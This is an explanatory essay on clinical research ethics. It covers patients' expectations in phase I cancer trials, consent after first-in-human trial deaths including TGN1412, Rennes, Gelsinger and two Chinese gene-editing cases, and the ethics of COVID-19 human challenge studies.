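Suppose 47 patients put their chance at 60% and the other 53 put theirs at 5%. The survey result is 47%, but the average expected chance is (47 × 60 + 53 × 5) / 100, or about 31%. If the 47 instead say 95% and the others say 40%, the survey result is still 47%, but the average expected chance is about 66%.

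The survey still shows that some patients were too hopeful, if "I expect my tumour to shrink" means that shrinkage is at least as likely as not. If 10 patients in 100 respond, at most 20 can have had a true chance of 50% or more, because 20 such patients would account for all 10 responses. So at least 27 of the 47 who expected shrinkage must be wrong about their chances. If 18 in 100 respond, at most 36 can have had such a chance, and at least 11 of the 47 must be wrong.

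The questionnaire offered shrinkage, no change, growth and "do not know". Patients who chose shrinkage may have meant only that it was the most likely of the three outcomes, which could be true if its chance was just over a third. With an 18% response rate, up to 54 patients in 100 could have such a chance and so be right. Doctors also record a tumour that shrinks only slightly as stable, though a patient who predicted shrinkage would reasonably consider the prediction correct.

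The answers about cure are harder to explain this way, because only 4.3% of patients had a complete response even in the most recent NCI trials, and cancers that disappear often come back.

### Does a high answer express a belief or a hope?

To find the average expected chance, researchers have to ask patients for a number, and the wording of the question turns out to matter a great deal. Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012), in *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*, tested this with 171 American patients who had agreed to join a trial but had not yet received the drug. About two-thirds were in phase I trials and the rest in phase II. The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials* gives the questions. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three groups:

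- The belief group rated, from 0% to 100%, how confident they were that the experimental therapy would control their cancer.
- The frequency group estimated how many of 100 participants would have their cancer controlled as a result of the therapy.
- The combination group answered the belief question, discussed their answer with the interviewer, and then answered the frequency question.

The average answer was 64.4 in the belief group and 43.1 in the frequency group. Because the researchers assigned patients at random, the two groups should have had similar knowledge of the trials. The belief question must therefore have measured something besides knowledge of how often the treatment works. Weinfurt and colleagues suggested that it let patients voice optimism, and that patients may feel nobody can call their confidence inaccurate. Some may also have believed that their own chances were better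 than other people's, which would be unrealistic optimism. The difference between the groups cannot distinguish these explanations. A third of the belief group answered exactly 50, which may often have meant "I don't know".

The combination group's answers fit the hope explanation less well. Weinfurt and colleagues expected that patients who had already expressed their confidence would give a lower, more factual estimate. But their average estimate was 51.6, higher than the frequency group's, though the difference could be due to chance. These patients may still have been expressing hope, or they may have believed that the treatment would work for about half the participants. Their first answer may also have raised their second.

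It is not clear that 43 in 100 is a large overestimate. Weinfurt and colleagues considered it higher than past results would justify, but the question was about "control", which a patient could reasonably take to include a tumour that stops growing. In the NCI trials, 48% of the patients assessed in 2000–05 had either a response or stable disease, and 62% did in 2013–19. By that measure, 43 is if anything slightly low. But the question specified control resulting from the therapy, and some tumours would have stayed the same size for a while without it, though trials with no comparison group cannot show how many.

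Lack of knowledge probably explains part of the high expectations. Patients who knew less about research gave higher answers to both questions, although the correlations were weak (−0.21 for belief and −0.27 for frequency). Patients who were generally optimistic or more spiritual gave higher answers only to the belief question. The frequency question, with "control" defined, is therefore a better way to check whether patients have understood the odds.

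Duke Health's *Patients' High Expectations of Benefit in Early Stage Clinical Trials* reports that in an earlier study by Weinfurt's team, only 16% of patients said they had based their answers on what clinicians or the consent process had told them. The most common reason patients gave was that a positive attitude would improve their chances of being helped. This supports the view that they were expressing hope, but their reason also depends on a factual claim, that optimism makes a drug work better. A patient who gives a high number to improve the odds may know the trial's success rate and still be wrong about what affects it.

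Longer interviews can show more clearly than a number how patients separate hope from expectation. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials*, a review of interview studies, reports that patients generally accepted that the trial was not expected to treat them but hoped that it would. Some compared the trial to a lottery, in which people buy a ticket without expecting to win. The studies differed on how well patients understood the trials, and one found poor comprehension.

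Weinfurt, in *Expert Point of View*, recommended that doctors help patients plan for every possible outcome instead of arguing with their optimism. Planning would also help doctors distinguish hope from a mistaken belief about the odds. A patient who claims to be 90% confident that the drug will work, but has made a will and discussed end-of-life care, is probably expressing hope. The doctor has more reason to worry if an equally confident patient refuses to discuss either on the grounds that the drug will work.

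### A smaller tumour does not always mean a longer life

Patients cannot work out how long they will live from even an accurate estimate of the response rate. A tumour can shrink and then grow back within months, and the drug's side effects can harm the patient in the meantime. A drug may also prolong life by slowing a tumour that never shrinks enough to count as a response. Researchers use the response rate in phase I because they can measure it quickly in a few patients, whereas showing an effect on survival takes a comparison group and more time.

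*Recruitment outcomes and toxicity trends in phase I oncology* gives results for 209 patients treated at one institution, nearly all in trials of immunotherapy or targeted drugs. About 22% of the patients who could be assessed for a response had one, which is high for phase I, but half of all the patients had died within about 8 months. Because there was no comparison group, we can't tell whether they would have died sooner without the drugs.

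Some later trials have comparison groups. *Proportion of patients in phase 2 oncology trials receiving treatments* (Ouimet, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of randomized trials in solid tumours. In phase II, patients who received the experimental drug died at practically the same rate as the comparison groups (hazard ratio 1.02, where 1 means no difference). In phase III, the death rate was about 12% lower with the experimental drug. Phase II drugs have already passed phase I, so phase I drugs are unlikely to do better on average.

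Since tumor response predicts survival only weakly, Ouimet and colleagues used a different measure in a study in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*. They calculated the share of patients who received a suitable dose of a drug that the FDA later approved for the same cancer, and called this the therapeutic proportion. FDA approval is a better sign than tumor shrinkage that a treatment is worth having, because the FDA considers both benefits and harms.

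In a sample of 400 trials with 25,002 patients, 16.2% of the patients received a treatment that was later approved. The figure falls to 9.3% if only approvals with substantial clinical benefit count. These figures do not apply to a patient entering the first stage of phase I, because the sample consisted of phase II trials and phase I "expansion cohorts", groups that researchers add once they have found a dose they expect to be active.

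Zhang, Fergusson and Kimmelman, in *Proportion of Patients in Phase 1 Oncology Trials Receiving Treatments* (2019), sampled 1,000 phase I trials that began between 2005 and 2010. Of 32,582 patients, 386 (1.2%) received a drug at a dose that the FDA later approved for their cancer. Including treatments that American clinical guidelines recommend raises the figure to 3.6%.

The 1.2% is not the chance of benefit either, because a patient's tumour may shrink on a drug that never wins approval, and many patients who receive a good drug don't benefit. Trials with higher response rates can even have lower rates of later approval. In the NCI data, patients in combination trials were more than four times as likely to respond as those in single-drug trials. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, patients in combination trials were less than a tenth as likely to receive a treatment that the FDA later approved.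 The two datasets covered different trials, but a patient who chose a trial by its response rate could easily receive a drug less likely to be approved.

Howard Hochster, an oncologist, argued in an editorial that the phase II figure of 16.2% may be too low. The figure rises to 38% if one counts drugs that the FDA approved for any disease at any dose, The Hospitalist reported. This shows that many of the drugs were useful to somebody, but approval for another cancer, or at a dose the patient did not receive, is weak evidence that the trial treatment was good for that patient.

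### Do phase I trials have therapeutic intent?

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the main professional body for American cancer doctors, holds that phase I cancer trials have therapeutic intent, meaning that they aim to treat patients as well as to test the drug. *Reaffirming and Clarifying the American Society of Clinical Oncology's Policy Statement* (Weber, Levit and colleagues, 2016) restated ASCO's policy on these trials. Chihara and colleagues warned that if doctors and insurers think phase I trials have little to offer patients, fewer people may join and insurers may be less willing to pay.

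Supporters of ASCO's view say that critics rely on outdated numbers. Markman (2008), in *Further evidence of clinical benefit associated with participation in phase I oncology*, objected that authors who called hope of benefit a misconception were citing old response rates below 5% or 6%. Naoko Takebe, one of the NCI researchers behind the 2022 analysis, similarly said in the National Cancer Institute's *Phase 1 cancer clinical trials benefit participants* that perceptions of benefit had not caught up with modern drug development. *Expansion cohorts in phase 1 oncology trials* reports that trial designs have changed too, with the median expansion cohort growing from 17 to 27 patients since an earlier review and researchers increasingly using these cohorts to look for early signs that a drug works.

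Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University and co-author of both studies of later approvals, takes the opposite view. In Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025), he argued that the scientific value of a phase I trial justifies its risks, rather than the prospect of getting a therapeutic drug. Ouimet, Kimmelman and their colleagues would therefore generally classify giving the drug in phase I as a research procedure, like an extra blood test. Researchers would then have to learn as much as possible from the trial, expose as few patients as they can, and explain that direct benefit is unlikely.

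The way researchers find the dose supports Kimmelman's position. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes the traditional "3 + 3" design, in which three patients take the lowest dose. If they tolerate it, the next three take a higher one, and so on until serious side effects appear. If a drug works only from the fifth dose level upwards, the first 12 patients cannot benefit from it. A doctor who wanted only to treat these patients would have no reason to give the first three the lowest dose. Sisk, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *Reprioritizing Risk and Benefit*, make the same criticism but conclude that researchers should change how they choose doses, because most participants join in the hope of benefit.

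Part of the disagreement comes from using "intent" for both the doctor's aims and the trial's design. An oncologist may sincerely offer a trial because it might help, and with some drugs it does, but that sincerity doesn't change the dose schedule or the patient's odds. Rising response rates show that some phase I patients benefit, but not that the protocol puts the patient's treatment first. Kimmelman's case is strongest for the lowest doses of a new drug, and ASCO's is strongest for an expansion cohort whose patients have a genetic marker that the drug targets. Calling both "a phase I trial with therapeutic intent" hides the difference in their chances of benefit, which matters most to the patient.

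### Can consent survive a mistaken expectation?

In *Phase 1 oncology trials and informed consent* (2013), Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe accepted the evidence that many phase I participants misunderstand the purpose of the trial and overestimate the benefit. They argued that this is a reason to improve disclosure and check participants' understanding, but that it does not necessarily invalidate consent.

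One good reason to agree is that an error may not change the decision. A patient who believes the chance is 40% when it is 10% might still join at 10%, or even at 2%. Many at the Royal Marsden may have been in this position, since 56% of those who rated the lack of other treatment options gave it the highest importance. But 84% gave the highest importance to shrinking the tumour, and the odds may have decided it for some of them. Neither the Royal Marsden survey nor Weinfurt's experiment gave patients the correct figure and asked them to decide again, so these studies don't show how many would have changed their minds.

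Joining a trial also takes up these patients' time. Someone with 8 months to live who attends a weekly clinic throughout will spend about 35 days there, and may have extra biopsies and side effects. Some people would accept this for a 40% chance that their tumor would shrink, but would prefer to spend the time at home if the chance were much smaller. A doctor can ask patients about this choice, using the chance of shrinkage for their own cancer and type of trial. In the most recent NCI trials for pancreatic cancer, that chance was between 1% and 2%.

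## What were participants told in first-in-human trials that went wrong?

Participants can also misjudge a trial because the researchers knew something and did not tell them. This matters most in first-in-human trials, where volunteers cannot learn from the experience of earlier patients. The table lists five trials that ended in death or serious injury.

| Trial | Intervention | Participants harmed | Outcome |
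|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1999 | A virus carrying a gene to the liver | Jesse Gelsinger, 18, with a mild inherited liver disorder | Died after four days |
| London, 2006 | TGN1412, an antibody | Six healthy men | Organ failure in all six, who survived |
| Rennes, 2016 | BIA 10-2474, taken daily by mouth | Healthy men | One died, four others fell ill |
| Shanghai, March 2025 | Gene editing aimed at the brain | A six-year-old girl with a mild developmental disorder | Died after seven days |
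| China, August 2025 | Gene editing aimed at the muscles | A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Died of a severe immune reaction |

Nobody predicted how people would react to the London drug. In Philadelphia and in the Shanghai brain trial, researchers had warnings that they did not pass on to everyone who needed them. The Rennes trial partly fits both descriptions, because nobody foresaw the first injury, but staff then gave five more men another dose. In the Duchenne trial, the danger of the dose was already publicly known, but it is not clear what the boy's parents had heard about that danger.

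### London: a reaction the monkeys did not have

TGN1412 activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a protein on their surface called CD28. The German company TeGenero hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune disease. On 13 March 2006, staff of the research contractor Parexel gave it to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. The six began to fall ill within about 90 minutes of their infusions. Their immune cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation, and all six needed intensive care.

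Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the men's dose, relative to body weight. The British medicines regulator found no sign that the company had hidden results or that staff had given the wrong dose, and concluded that the drug had most likely acted in people in a way nobody had predicted. Later laboratory work offered an explanation: the human T cells mainly responsible for the reaction carry CD28, which the equivalent cells in those monkeys lack, so more tests on the same species would not have helped.

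Better wording on the consent form could have done little to protect these men. They could truthfully have been told that they would be the first people to take the drug, that it activated the immune system, and that monkeys had tolerated far more of it. The last point would probably have reassured them. The standard sentence about unforeseeable risks would have added little.

Even so, doctors already knew that some other antibodies aimed at T cells could trigger the release of cytokines, so a careful investigator could have named this kind of harm without knowing how severe it would be. That knowledge was a reason to give the drug more cautiously.

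### Rennes: a warning in the middle of a trial

BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial was developing it, and a French contractor, Biotrial, ran the trial. About 84 people had taken it in single doses or smaller daily doses without serious harm. On 6 January 2016, six men began taking 50 mg a day. One of them became ill on the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The man in hospital died on 17 January, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms.

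An expert committee of the French medicines agency found nothing in the earlier results that predicted this kind of brain injury. But it criticized the daily dose of 50 mg, which was two and a half times the previous daily dose and far more than was needed to block the enzyme completely. None of the 84 earlier participants had taken 50 mg day after day, so having that many was less reassuring than it might seem.

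By the morning of 11 January, the men's consent forms were out of date because one of them had fallen ill. Government inspectors faulted Biotrial for giving the other five their sixth dose without first checking on his condition, and for not telling them about him so that they could decide whether to continue. The five had already taken five doses, so no one can say whether skipping the sixth would have spared them. But their right to withdraw was of little use while they didn't know that another participant was ill.

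### Philadelphia: warnings left off the form

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild deficiency of a liver enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the blood, and diet and medication kept it under control. The severe form kills many newborns. The University of Pennsylvania researchers had considered treating these babies first, but ethicists advised them that the parents of a dying baby could not consent freely. The researchers therefore enrolled adults with mild disease, who could decide for themselves but had much more to lose.

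Haseltine reports in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates* that Gelsinger received a high dose of the virus on 13 September 1999, had a severe immune response within hours, and died four days later of respiratory and multiorgan failure. FDA inspectors later found that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. They also found that earlier participants' liver reactions had been serious enough that the researchers should have paused the trial.

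The monkeys had received a stronger version of the virus at a higher dose, so their deaths were not direct evidence of what would happen to Gelsinger. This could justify explaining the difference on the consent form, but not omitting the deaths. The earlier participants' liver reactions are harder to dismiss because they occurred in people in the same trial.

### Shanghai: what the parents of "Mei" heard

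The girl who died in Shanghai, whom the journal Science called Mei to protect her family, had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome. A single wrong letter in one gene had slowed her development. Live Science's *6-year-old in China dies after experimental treatment, investigation finds* describes her case as mild and says people with the syndrome typically have a normal life expectancy. In July 2023, her parents approached Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine. His team developed a base editor, a tool that changes one letter of DNA, for her mutation. Modified viruses injected into her spinal fluid would carry the editor to her brain. Nobody had yet used gene editing in a person's brain.

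Borrell reported in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* that the parents put in about $860,000 from their savings and from relatives. A Shanghai government task force gave a breakdown in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. The family donated 5.337 million yuan for the research, most of it to a company that made the viruses and another that tested the treatment in large animals. They also gave four members of the research team money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan, of which one researcher received at least 900,000. Some of the people who judged and explained the risks had therefore taken money from the family.

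This trial does not fit the usual account of the therapeutic misconception. Mei was the only participant, and the researchers had designed the treatment for her, so her parents would have been right to think it was meant to help her in particular. It was still an experiment, because nobody knew whether it would work or what other effects it would have.

The clearest warning came from a toxicology study in monkeys. According to Live Science, it found moderate to severe liver damage in four of them, one of which also had kidney damage. The task force found that Zilong Qiu's team did not pass the safety report to the head of the clinical study in time. The hospital's ethics board had already approved the trial on 2 January 2025, without receiving the extra safety data it had asked for. The parents signed the consent form on 20 February, the monkey report was finished that month, and a doctor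 injected the viruses on 24 March. This left at least 24 days to stop the trial or speak to the parents again.

Researchers also had warnings from other gene therapies. The hospital attributed Mei's death to thrombotic microangiopathy, in which an immune reaction causes blood clots in small vessels. *From molecular correction to functional rescue* describes the same complication in earlier programmes for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where platelets fell, red blood cells were destroyed and kidneys were injured in a reproducible sequence. *Disease-modifying therapies for Rett syndrome* reports that a participant in a trial for another brain disorder died of an extreme inflammatory reaction to a high dose. These cases showed that a treatment like Mei's could be fatal, though not how likely she was to die.

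Her parents, by contrast, heard from Zilong Qiu that the university could ensure her safety but could not guarantee that the treatment would work, according to Live Science. McCarthy's *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* cites recordings in which he assured them that there would be "no safety catastrophes". They therefore knew that the outcome was uncertain but had reason to think that the worst possibility was no improvement.

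Accounts of the consent form differ slightly. The task force found that it disclosed possible serious complications but did not emphasize the risk of death. Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026) reports that the form never explicitly mentioned death, and that the parents said the doctors never raised it either. Both accounts could be true if the form named complications that can be fatal without saying so. A doctor would know that they can be, but Mei's father, a software engineer, might not. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, told Science that the possibility of death should always be mentioned in a first-in-human trial. This is a sensible minimum, because researchers can do it without knowing how likely death is.

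It is less clear what the parents knew about the animal results. In *The M Case*, the Chinese bioethicist Renzong Qiu (2026) wrote that Zilong Qiu may have deliberately concealed the organ damage from the parents. Live Science reports that the parents did hear about the animal results, but that the scientists seemed unconcerned. If that is right, the parents had some of the facts needed for understanding but no help with appreciation, which means judging what those facts meant for their daughter.

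Mei also had her own version of the form. Borrell quotes its explanation of her mutation: "Your 'book' has a small mistake". A six-year-old needs simple language, and *More than one and less than many* (Birko and Zawati, 2026) cites the view that a young child's agreement depends largely on the parents' decision. Parents need the same standard of information as adults who consent for themselves, so a gentle children's form is acceptable only if the parents' form covers what the children's form leaves out.

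Renzong Qiu argued that the ethics board should have rejected the trial whatever the parents had agreed to. He would prohibit trials of new therapies that carry a risk of death or severe, irreversible harm. Taken literally, this would rule out many treatments for fatal diseases, where a patient may reasonably accept such a risk. His narrower point, that researchers should not expose a child with mild symptoms to that risk, is much more convincing. Mei had a mild condition and, unlike Gelsinger, whose condition was manageable, could not decide whether to take part.

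The death did not become public until 23 July 2026, when Science and Retraction Watch published their joint investigation. Before that, a district health department had fined the hospital about $3,600. On 13 November 2026, the Shanghai task force announced that the authorities had dismissed Zilong Qiu and the first author of his team's paper in *Nature*, and barred both from government science projects for five years. The head of the clinical study lost his post as research director, and the ethics board's chair and the director of its office were also penalized. The task force found no fabricated data in the paper, but found that the methods described differed from those the team had used. It also faulted the researchers for leaving out the monkey safety report, the death and their conflicts of interest. *Nature* attached an editor's note to the paper on 29 July and, according to Retraction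 Watch, began its own investigation, which appears to be still open.

### The Duchenne trial: a known dose risk

Less than two weeks after Mei's death became public, the American outlet STAT revealed another death. HuidaGene Therapeutics, a Shanghai company, confirmed on 5 August 2026 that a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys the muscles, had died a year earlier in its first-in-human trial. He developed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, during a severe immune reaction to a high dose of virus, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*又一名儿童死于基因编辑试验*, 2026).

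The first boy in the trial had received a low dose and produced only traces of the missing muscle protein. The company then raised the dose to about 100 trillion viral particles per kilogram of body weight. Its former chief executive, Lu Yingming, later acknowledged that such a dose was known to have potentially serious side effects.

Published evidence had shown the danger. *Immune Toxicities in AAV Gene Therapy* describes a 27-year-old man with Duchenne who died of respiratory failure after a different gene therapy at the same dose per kilogram, despite receiving three kinds of immune suppression. His lungs were already weak, so researchers could have argued that a boy who could still walk was at lower risk. But *又一例基因治疗患儿死亡背后* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, cites an analysis of muscle-targeted trials in which every trial above this dose reported serious adverse events.

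In its reported statement, HuidaGene explained how the boy died but not what his parents had learned about the dose, so it is impossible to tell whether the company failed to pass on a warning to them. It did keep the death from the wider public for a year. The hospital reported the death to its own ethics board, according to 虎嗅网, and the company submitted its findings to a journal in January 2026. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Duchenne-Muskeldystrophie* (2026) reported that the findings appeared in *Cell* that November and that the treatment had partly restored the muscle protein in the boys, but the effect was small.

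Secrecy about one trial can also affect consent in another. The boy died more than four months after Mei, before her death became public. The treatments differed, but both used modified viruses of the same family and provoked fatal immune reactions. News of her death might have led his parents or doctors to ask more questions.

### Safeguards that do not depend on consent

Researchers can limit unforeseen harm by controlling how much of a drug they give, to whom and how quickly. To set the starting dose, they traditionally take the highest dose that caused no harm in animals, convert it to an equivalent human dose, and divide by at least 10. For TGN1412, the highest harmless dose in monkeys was 50 mg/kg. Dividing by 3.1 converted this to a human dose of about 16 mg/kg, and the safety factor of 10 reduced it to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, a sixteenth of that limit.

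The starting dose was enough to occupy around 90% of the drug's targets on human T cells, although it looked cautious. The calculation reduced a dose that was safe for monkeys, so it relied on the assumption that monkeys and people would react alike. The alternative is to use tests on human cells and the drug's binding strength to estimate the lowest dose that should have any effect in humans, and to start at that dose if it is lower than the one based on animals. The European Medicines Agency recommended this approach for high-risk drugs in 2007.

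Another safeguard is sentinel dosing, which means giving the drug to one person and waiting before treating anyone else. In London, staff began a new infusion every 10 minutes, so the last of the eight men started 70 minutes after the first. The first symptoms came roughly an hour after an infusion. Waiting a day after the first man could have spared the other five who received the drug. Sentinel dosing is much less likely to catch rarer reactions, because a harm that affects 1 person in 6 has only a 1 in 6 chance of appearing in the first person.

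The interval between participants must also be longer than the harm takes to appear. In Rennes, researchers would have seen no harm if they had waited one day after a single dose, because the first man fell ill on his fifth day. They would have had to let one or two men finish several days of treatment before the others began.

Stopping rules specify in advance which events will halt dosing, so that investigators do not have to decide under pressure whether a reaction is severe enough to stop. They work only if people report and act on those events. The FDA's finding about the earlier liver reactions in Philadelphia suggests that a written rule did not protect Gelsinger. In Rennes, a rule suspending all dosing as soon as a volunteer went to hospital would have prevented the sixth dose.

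Gene therapy makes some of these precautions harder to use. 虎嗅网 reports that people usually develop antibodies to the virus after a first treatment, which can make a second one impossible. A patient who receives a low dose may therefore lose the chance to receive an effective one. This gives investigators a reason to start higher for the patient's sake, even though a lower dose would be safer and would teach them what they need to know. Sentinel dosing and intervals could not protect later participants in Mei's trial because there were none. Safety depended almost entirely on the animal results, the dose, the immune suppression and the ethics board. Her doctors gave her a steroid, although Live Science reports that American doctors now often choose stronger immune-suppressing drugs.

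Outside review is a further safeguard. Both Chinese gene-editing deaths occurred in investigator-initiated trials, which doctors at major hospitals could run after local review without approval from the national drug regulator. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) mentions a third death, in a trial of a therapy from RiboX Therapeutics, and new rules since May 2026 that limit such trials to top hospitals. Xiao Xiao, a gene therapy executive, told 每日经济新闻 that similar trials approved by the national regulator had had no fatal side effects. This is some evidence for stricter review, but the two kinds of trial may have tested treatments with different risks. Even with regulatory approval, patients have died of liver failure after a Duchenne gene therapy.

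### Where forms mention that a drug is new

*Improving oncology first-in-human and Window of opportunity informed consent forms* (Avinger, Sibold and colleagues, 2023) examined 20 ordinary consent forms for first-in-human cancer trials at one American centre. Nineteen stated in the section on risks that the drug had never been tested in humans. Only five of those also mentioned it near the beginning, in the section on the study's purpose. The remaining form did not mention it.

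The researchers then interviewed 17 patients who had agreed to join such trials. Fourteen wanted the information in the purpose section, 12 wanted it in the risks section, and many chose both. Fifteen thought it should come early in the form, and Avinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that people read the first two sections most thoroughly.

Only 10 of the 17 patients understood that they were in a first-in-human trial. With so few patients from one centre, the share among similar patients could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. The study did not test whether moving the sentence improves understanding, so where the sentence appeared may not explain why seven patients were unaware. They may have read it and forgotten, or paid more attention to what a doctor told them. Whatever the reason, a patient who does not know that the drug is new to humans cannot judge how incomplete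 the list of risks is likely to be.

Animal results were easier to find. Eighteen of the 20 forms listed side effects seen in animals, and 14 of the 17 patients thought it important to include results from animal or other laboratory studies. Ten of the patients wanted to know the specific side effects. The others may have had too much to read already, or doubted that animal results would help them decide. A form could state briefly near the beginning that nobody has taken the drug before, that the risks listed come from animals, and that the drug could cause death. Patients who want the details could then find them in the risks section.

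## Can anyone validly consent to a risk that nobody can quantify?

A consent form can state that nobody knows all the risks, but philosophers disagree about whether a person who signs it has validly consented to them. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to learn about a disease or to test a vaccine or treatment, are a good test case. The volunteers are healthy, so they are unlikely to mistake the study for medical care. If their consent is flawed, the most likely reason is that they could not know what they were risking.

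### How a challenge trial works

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease in daily life. Many participants never come across the germ. In a challenge trial, researchers expose everyone to the germ, so they need far fewer people and less time. They first look for a dose that infects most unvaccinated volunteers without making them seriously ill. They can then give new volunteers the vaccine or a placebo, wait for the immune system to respond, and expose both groups.

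Challenge studies, which deliberately infect volunteers, have a good safety record. *Experiences of participants in ETEC controlled human infection model studies*, a study of volunteers infected with a type of *E. coli* that causes diarrhoea, cites a review of 308 challenge studies from 1980 to 2021. Of 15,046 participants, 24 had a serious adverse event, and the studies reported no deaths or permanent damage. If the risk of death had been 1 in 5,000, the chance of seeing no deaths among that many people would have been only about 5%. But this record is an average over many diseases, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a new one.

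### The first COVID-19 challenge study

*Human challenge models for vaccine development* describes a British study of COVID-19 in 2021 as the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic. Killingley, Mann and colleagues reported the results in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (2022). Nearly 27,000 people registered their interest online. The researchers chose 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29, with no known vaccination or earlier infection, and screened out anyone with known risk factors for severe disease. Volunteers received up to £4,565 for their time and inconvenience, including at least 17 days in quarantine.

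Each volunteer received nose drops containing 10 TCID50 of virus. One TCID50 is the amount that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it. The dose was a tenth of the starting dose that a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group had suggested. The researchers gave the drops to three people first and then seven more, and planned to treat these ten with the antiviral drug remdesivir as soon as tests confirmed an infection. After reviewing the results from these ten, the safety board decided that later volunteers did not need this precaution.

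Two volunteers turned out to have had antibodies before they received the virus. Eighteen of the other 34 (53%) became infected. Sixteen of them had mild to moderate symptoms, seven had a temperature above 37.8°C, and none had a serious adverse event. Eighteen people are too few to show that the infection was safe, because even with a 15% risk of a serious event, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The main evidence that the risk was low came from the many young adults who had caught the virus naturally.

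Loss of smell was the most persistent symptom that volunteers noticed. Fifteen of the 18 had some disturbance of smell, and nine lost the sense completely for a time. After 180 days, five still reported a problem, although only one had a measurable impairment. That person's score on a 40-point smell test had fallen from 31 to 9, then recovered to 23.

Killingley and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand the long-term effects of COVID-19 when they began. When the first volunteers started in March 2021, hardly anyone had been observed for much more than a year after infection, so nobody could know what might appear after five or ten years. The researchers planned to follow the volunteers for a year and check for lasting smell disturbance and neurological problems. They could name some possible harms, but not say how often these would happen or how long they would last.

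One such harm may have occurred. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) reports on volunteers who did 11 short computer tasks before receiving the virus and repeatedly over the following year. Relative to their own starting point, volunteers who became infected scored lower than those who did not. The researchers had predicted that this difference would be gone after a year, but it was still there. They described the changes as small, and no volunteer reported lasting problems with thinking or memory.

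The finding is uncertain because the groups were small and the difference at one year was only just statistically significant. Infection was also not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if the finding is right, infection had a lasting effect that the researchers did not expect and the volunteers did not notice.

### The case for infecting volunteers

In the first weeks of the pandemic, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith argued for challenge trials in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020). They proposed testing vaccines on about 100 deliberately infected volunteers instead of in a conventional phase 3 trial, then checking short-term safety in at least 3,000 vaccinated people who would not be deliberately infected. They thought this could bring a vaccine months earlier and save thousands or even millions of lives.

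They gave two reasons why it would be acceptable to put volunteers at risk. The first was consent. Society asks volunteer firefighters to enter burning buildings and lets people donate organs to relatives, and an adult who passes several comprehension tests can likewise consent to being infected. The second was that the net risk would be low. The researchers would recruit healthy adults aged 20 to 45 from places where the virus was spreading quickly, monitor them closely, and guarantee them the best available care. Many of these people would probably have caught the virus anyway.

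The argument about net risk is especially useful when nobody knows the size of the risk. Suppose a volunteer has a 60% chance of catching the virus in the coming months. Joining the study raises this to 100% at most, so it adds no more than two-fifths of the chance of long-term damage from one infection. The volunteer can make this comparison without knowing that chance, provided that deliberate infection is no more harmful than natural infection.

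The calculation also assumes that people who don't join won't be vaccinated before they are exposed to the virus. By March 2021 Britain had been vaccinating people for three months, and the researchers had to exclude 217 registrants because they were already vaccinated. A young adult who stayed out of the study had a good chance of being vaccinated first. Joining therefore added a larger share of a participant's total risk than it would have a year earlier.

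The expected benefit had changed too. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, objected that the possibility of a faster vaccine cannot justify such studies unless there is also some expectation that people will receive it. Conventional trials produced the first vaccines. The British study set out to find a suitable dose, and it also showed how the infection develops and how well rapid tests detect infectious people. Those results were useful, but they were not the benefit that Eyal and colleagues had used to justify the risk.

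### What if there is no treatment?

Critics also objected that doctors had no reliable way to rescue a volunteer who became seriously ill. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* contrasts COVID-19 with typhoid and group A streptococcus, which researchers had studied for decades and could treat with antibiotics. WHO guidance supports a version of this objection. Under *Human Challenge Trials for Vaccine Development* (2016), a challenge trial is inappropriate if no therapy can prevent death or lessen the disease and the disease either has a high death rate or may appear after a long and uncertain delay.

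A WHO working group took a more permissive view of treatment in 2020. In *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues held that a specific cure is one way to reduce risk but not a requirement, since ethics boards already approve challenge studies of dengue and rhinovirus (a cause of the common cold), which have no specific cure. They estimated that about 1% of infected people aged 18 to 30 would need hospital care and 0.03% would die. At that rate of hospitalization, a study that infected 18 people would have about a 17% chance of putting at least one in hospital. These estimates included people with health problems, so the risk for carefully screened volunteers was probably lower.

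The London researchers kept an antibody treatment in reserve and never needed it, but a rescue treatment helps only with harm that doctors can detect in time. It would do little for a change in memory that the volunteer has not noticed, or for a disease that appears ten years later. The lack of treatment therefore matters more for long-term effects than for the acute illness.

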